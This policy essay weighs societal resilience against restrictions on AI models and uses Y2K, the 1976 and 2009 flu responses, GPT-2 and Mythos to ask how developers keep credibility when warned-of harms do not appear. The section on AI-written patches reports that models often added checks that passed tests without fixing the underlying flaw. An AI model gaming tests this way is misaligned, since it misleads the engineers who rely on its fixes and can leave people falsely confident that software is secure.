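Patching, screening and surveillance work against a danger whether or not it comes from AI. Bernardi and colleagues explain why by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Weight security and misuse classifiers affect the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that affect the later stages "adaptation". These measures take as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

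There are three kinds of adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy. For a power grid, avoidance could include deterring attackers by making it easier to prosecute them across borders. Defence could include finding and fixing flaws in the grid's software, and remedy could include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues think restrictions on models will work less well as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Society therefore has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked, a capacity Bernardi and colleagues call resilience.

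Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by arguing that estimates of AI risk rest on neither an adequate record of similar events nor a precise model. They therefore think policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They list three groups of these "no regret" policies. The first protects institutions such as the free press, the second builds research and technical expertise in government, and the third includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections and incentives for defenders to use AI.

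Narayanan and Kapoor use the term loosely. A policy can help in every future and still cost more than it is worth, and they don't compare the costs with the benefits. Whistleblower protections are probably worth their cost in every future because they are cheap. Supporting a country's newspapers might cost a great deal and would need a separate justification.

They also recommend a fourth group of policies, including open releases of model weights, but admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, though changing course is hard once the weights are public.

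In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" government intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts companies instead of attackers, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They think such restrictions will have to get steadily harsher, for much the same reasons as Toner. As a warning, they describe the US government's attempts to restrict encryption. The government later abandoned those attempts, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

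Their history also shows that adapting can be painful. They acknowledge that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down the biggest shopping sites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. Society could learn from those attacks because it could repair the websites afterwards. It couldn't recover from an engineered pandemic in the same way, so the history of the internet is a much better guide to hacking risks than to biological ones.

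Resilience and restrictions can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time. A few extra months achieve little if restrictions are the only safeguard, but they help a hospital that is already replacing its old software.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' failure to invest in resilience on the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must coordinate, and thousands of organisations must improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict a single AI company with one order. Incentives are another obstacle, because a town that pays to detect an outbreak early also protects its neighbours. A safeguard can therefore be worth its cost to society, whichever capability appears, but a bad deal for whoever pays for it.

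Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it should be central to managing AI risks. Even so, Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500 per cent in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. That commitment will protect people only once the money is spent well. In November, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group concerned with the computers that run factories and utilities, was still urging the American government to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The coalition had held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations.

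### Using AI to prove that software is safe

AI can speed up some of this defensive work. The best example is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. A long run without a crash doesn't prove that no bugs are left. Even a 10-byte input has 256^10 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^24, and a computer testing a billion every second would need 38 million years to try them all.

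Formal verification replaces trial runs with a proof that covers every permitted input, and a computer can check the proof. Verification used to take years of expert work, such as the 20 person-years spent on seL4, the core of a small operating system. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The proofs are limited in scope, despite the number of libraries involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most ordinary computers use other kinds of chip. The proofs show that the test programs won't crash or misuse memory, but a program that doesn't crash can still give a wrong answer or reveal a password.

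Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean very different things by "verified". A hospital buying verified software would need to know exactly what the proof covers.

Someone also has to use the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three reasons why verified code is rare: programmers lack the tools, verification is expensive, and people may not adopt the code. Claude has made verification much cheaper and could probably also help build tools for old programming languages such as COBOL, but organisations still have to test and install the new code.

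AI is less reliable at repairing software when its work is checked less strictly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, but skilled engineers still have to review the patches, because a bad patch can be worse than none if it convinces people they are safe. This need for review limits how much time AI can save.

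### Where the idea runs out

The most expensive safeguards are the hardest to call no-regret. An SL5 data centre, built to keep out the most capable governments, would have few other uses if no model ever needed that much protection. Early design studies might be low-regret because they cost little and shorten later work, but whether to build still depends on guesses about the danger.

Resilience also takes time to build, and it can take longer than a developer's own safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent. The systems that need protecting are also changing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they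 can guard against its risks.

A no-regret safeguard doesn't need a trigger, because waiting for evidence of the danger gains nothing. This helps when the work takes many years. But nobody can start everything at once. A government that can afford either better disease surveillance or repairs to its hospitals' software this year still has to forecast which danger is closer.

A government could also use the label as an excuse, paying for a list of popular measures and feeling that it had dealt with AI without deciding whether to fund secure data centres or restrict the release of dangerous models. Those decisions are hard because someone will regret them if the forecast is wrong. Patching and DNA screening would limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, but each protects against only one kind of attack, and a thief with the whole model could use it for others.

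## Credibility after a prepared-for threat does not appear

When people prepare for a threat and nothing happens, they learn very little about whether they needed to prepare, because good preparation and a false alarm look the same afterwards. The Year 2000 computer problem, for example, was partly a danger averted and partly an overreaction. The American swine flu programme of 1976 was an overreaction to a reasonable worry, and the 2009 influenza pandemic was real but milder than officials had feared. AI developers now issue similar warnings but publish little of the data that would let anyone check them later.

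### Why a quiet outcome is ambiguous

Successful preparation makes a threat look as if it had never been serious, an effect called the preparedness paradox. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit their preparations with stopping something that was never coming.

Suppose an observer thinks a threat is as likely to be real as not, and that preparation would stop a real one 95 per cent of the time. If nothing happens, the chance that the threat was real is

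(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49 per cent

The observer started with a 50 per cent estimate that the threat was real, so seeing no harm has barely changed it. If nobody had prepared, and a real threat would have done visible harm 90 per cent of the time, seeing no harm would have cut the estimate to 9 per cent.

The most useful evidence of whether preparation was needed comes from people who faced the same threat without preparing. Near misses, blocked attempts, and tests that trigger the failure in a safe setting also help. All of this evidence can mislead. The unprepared may have benefited from other people's preparations, a fault found in a test might have done little damage in real use, and a blocked attacker might have failed anyway.

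### The Year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

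The Y2K faults were real. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a consultant who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, describes what happened when companies set their clocks forward as a test. A Swedish nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor, and the security system at a Chrysler factory wouldn't let anyone in or out. Tests of 832 industrial controllers at the food company Kraft give a better idea of how common such faults were. About 10 per cent of the controllers used dates, and 4 per cent of those had a problem. That is about three controllers, any one of which could have stopped a production line.

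In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and cites Italy as evidence. The Italian government's Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and Italy repaired only its critical systems. That September, a US Senate panel warned of possible breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare.

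But Italy had prepared more than its reputation suggested. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 the United States spent $195 per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Measuring spending per line roughly adjusts for how much each country relied on computers. Countries that started late also got more for their money, because automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of business software from $1–$2 in 1996 to a few pennies later on. Italy's experience suggests that a cheaper, later effort was enough, but it doesn't show that no effort was needed.

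Small businesses are a better comparison, because many of them really did nothing until something broke. Quiggin thinks most large organisations should have done the same, except with critical systems that had to run continuously.

That approach works only if somebody notices the failure. At a hospital in Sheffield, unrepaired software miscalculated mothers' ages and gave 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Four of the women gave birth to babies with the condition, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff noticed the odd results but assumed they were testing a different mix of women, and the error lasted more than four months. Other failures may never have become public. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said people abroad had hidden problems out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett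 disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

The clearest overreaction concerned embedded chips, the processors inside equipment such as lifts and fax machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin adds that consultants had expected about a third of all failures to occur during 1999. When no critical system failed that year, organisations had good reason to scale back their preparations, but few did.

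Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on Y2K, argued that private spending proved the work was necessary, because company boards wouldn't have let anyone squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). I find Quiggin's account of the incentives more convincing. A manager who spent too little risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, for any failure, while one who spent too much could credit the spending for the quiet outcome. Even careful companies would therefore overspend.

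Y2K repairs to critical systems were a real case of the preparedness paradox, while much of the checking of ordinary equipment was an overreaction. Nobody knows how much was spent on each. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its government's final report was only 17 pages long and did not analyse costs and benefits. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

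### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected at least 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. Sencer and Millar (2006) defend that decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Sencer had proposed it as director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it in December after an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

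Comparing countries that prepared with countries that didn't is much clearer for the 1976 swine flu than for Y2K. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) advised its members to wait and see, and that one of its officials said no country besides the United States planned mass vaccination. No pandemic appeared in those other countries either, so this was a false alarm. American vaccination can't explain the absence of a pandemic, because it began months after the Fort Dix outbreak and investigators had found no wider spread.

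Dehner finds that the WHO's advice to wait depended heavily on how little vaccine its members could make, so it wasn't simply a better judgment of the risk. Had a pandemic come, waiting would have repeated the failures of 1957 and 1968, when the disease peaked before any country could vaccinate enough people. The absence of a pandemic therefore doesn't prove that waiting was a good decision.

The new health secretary asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) describes a "progressive loss of credibility" for health authorities. In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Manufacturers had to start production almost immediately, but the government could have stored the vaccine until a trigger that everyone could understand,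 such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Sceptical state officials claimed that they could then have planned and vaccinated within two months.

Like the two-stage plan for SL5 security, this risks the second stage taking too long. Sencer and Millar recall that officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. They still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and note that $137 million was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. But Neustadt and Fineberg estimate that the vaccine's side effect killed one in every two million people vaccinated, or about 20 people.

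*The Swine Flu Affair* is Neustadt and Fineberg's study of the 1976 US vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came. A television reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They didn't measure how much trust the agency had lost, so this is an informed judgement.

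### The 2009 pandemic

In 2009 another new influenza virus spread around the world, and governments bought large amounts of vaccine. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and politician, told a Council of Europe hearing that the world had spent about $18 billion and vaccinated millions "for no good reason". According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, he accused the WHO of turning ordinary flu into a pandemic by changing the definition.

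Early death counts seemed to support him. Troy's *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives a WHO figure of 18,500 deaths for the 2009 pandemic, compared with about a million for the 1968 pandemic. But the WHO figure included only laboratory-confirmed deaths. *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation* (Dawood and colleagues, 2012) put the toll at about 284,000, with a range of 152,000 to 575,000.

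The pandemic was therefore real, and vaccination doesn't explain why it was fairly mild. In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The virus was less deadly than officials had feared, so the pandemic is a weak example of the preparedness paradox.

It is harder to judge whether governments overreacted, because they had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the disease would be. An independent British review, led by Deirdre Hine in 2010, put the UK's costs at about £1.2 billion and found the response proportionate. In 2011, a WHO review chaired by Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO for having no consistent measure of severity. The word "pandemic" led people to expect mass death, though it referred mainly to how widely the virus had spread.

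American officials had paid close attention to the lessons of 1976. Even so, news coverage, official messages and the public's view of the vaccine didn't match, according to Gerwin's *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (2012).

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The best evidence from real disasters concerns tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for tornado strength and other influences on casualties. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. They also concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by issuing warnings for more tornadoes if this also meant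 more false alarms, because the harm from the false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of the extra warnings.

In the laboratory study *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Giving volunteers the probability of freezing improved their decisions more and led them to follow the advice more often.

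Politicians have a further reason to neglect preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

The tornado figures don't apply directly to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, and people in some areas hear many of them, whereas AI warnings are rarer and much harder to settle. But the research gives developers a reason to separate early triggers from public warnings. A false alarm that only starts engineering work uses money and staff time. If the company also announces that a catastrophe may be near, a false alarm may make people less likely to believe the next announcement.

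### GPT-2

The AI industry's best-known false alarm concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a small version at first. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

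OpenAI had been more cautious than the headlines, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model. When OpenAI released the original, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Once GPT-2's weights were public, OpenAI could no longer prevent misuse, so what followed roughly shows what happens without safeguards. There was no obvious wave of GPT-2 disinformation. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but the warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm rather than a danger averted. Later models made convincing fake text easy to produce, which supports the general worry but doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

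The delay in releasing GPT-2 did little direct harm, since it lasted nine months and the model had few practical uses, but it did lasting damage to developers' credibility. Sceptics could now cite GPT-2 whenever a developer called a model too dangerous to release.

### Were the warnings about Mythos hype?

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people called the decision "scare-mongering" for marketing purposes. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to them. Anthropic released a public version only two months later, and its safety decisions tended to suit its business. With Fable 5, for example, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, even though it had promised some business customers that it would keep none. It also planned to secretly weaken the model for people building competing language models, though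 it later agreed to tell them when it did so.

Even so, Stratechery found it plausible that the model was unusually good at hacking and that the cautious release was justified. It also said that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show whether the danger was real.

Outside evidence is more useful. AISI and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, but they did not confirm that it was much better at finding them.

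It is hard to know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Its partners spent the following months repairing software, so defences were better by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If attacks with open models prove manageable, some people will say the April warning was exaggerated and others will credit the repairs. Researchers could partly settle this by comparing organisations that installed the repairs with similar ones that didn't, provided somebody collects the data now.

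### What developers can publish

Developers could start by giving probabilities. In 1976, health officials told President Ford that a pandemic was possible but refused to say how likely it was. This left him no grounds for changing course as the months passed without another outbreak. If a developer gives a 10 per cent chance of serious misuse, one year without any can't prove it wrong, but its record becomes informative over time. If it issued ten independent warnings at 10 per cent each, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none came true. With 30 such warnings, the chance would be only 4 per cent, so if none came true, outsiders could fairly conclude that the developer was exaggerating.

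Anthropic acknowledged its uncertainty when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, but it gave no probability. It also withheld details of the biological threats that worried it most, in case publishing them encouraged an attempt. That reason is sensible, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust. A developer could let independent experts see the details and publish their conclusions.

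Data on blocked attempts would show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model, but raw totals would be misleading. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of them, or 5,000. If it also blocks ten real attempts, only 0.2 per cent of the blocks are real, and a company that announced "5,010 attacks stopped" would overstate the number of attacks by a factor of about 500. Developers should have specialists review a random sample of blocked requests and report how many were serious, how many were harmless and how many they could not classify. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring should already provide much of this data.

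A low count of attempted misuse wouldn't prove the safeguard unnecessary, since a strong classifier may deter people from trying. Developers could also report what attackers managed to do in tests with the safeguard switched off. Companies ran a similar kind of test before 2000, when they set their computers' clocks forward to see what would fail.

Criteria for removing a safeguard matter just as much. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to state in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. A developer might promise to narrow or remove a misuse classifier if two independent laboratory trials found that the model gave novices no meaningful help. The developer would also need to say how large the trials must be, because a small one could easily miss a real effect.

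Anthropic kept the option of switching off ASL-3 for a model that turned out not to need it, but no developer appears to have announced switching off a major safeguard for this reason. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier only narrowed what the classifier blocked.

Anthropic may have had little reason to settle whether Opus 4 needed the protection, because newer models needed it anyway. But developers face the same incentives as managers dealing with the Y2K bug before 2000. Few people will thank a company for removing an unnecessary safeguard, and many will blame it if something then goes wrong. A fixed review date would help, especially if the company had to publish its reasons for keeping the safeguard as well as for removing it.
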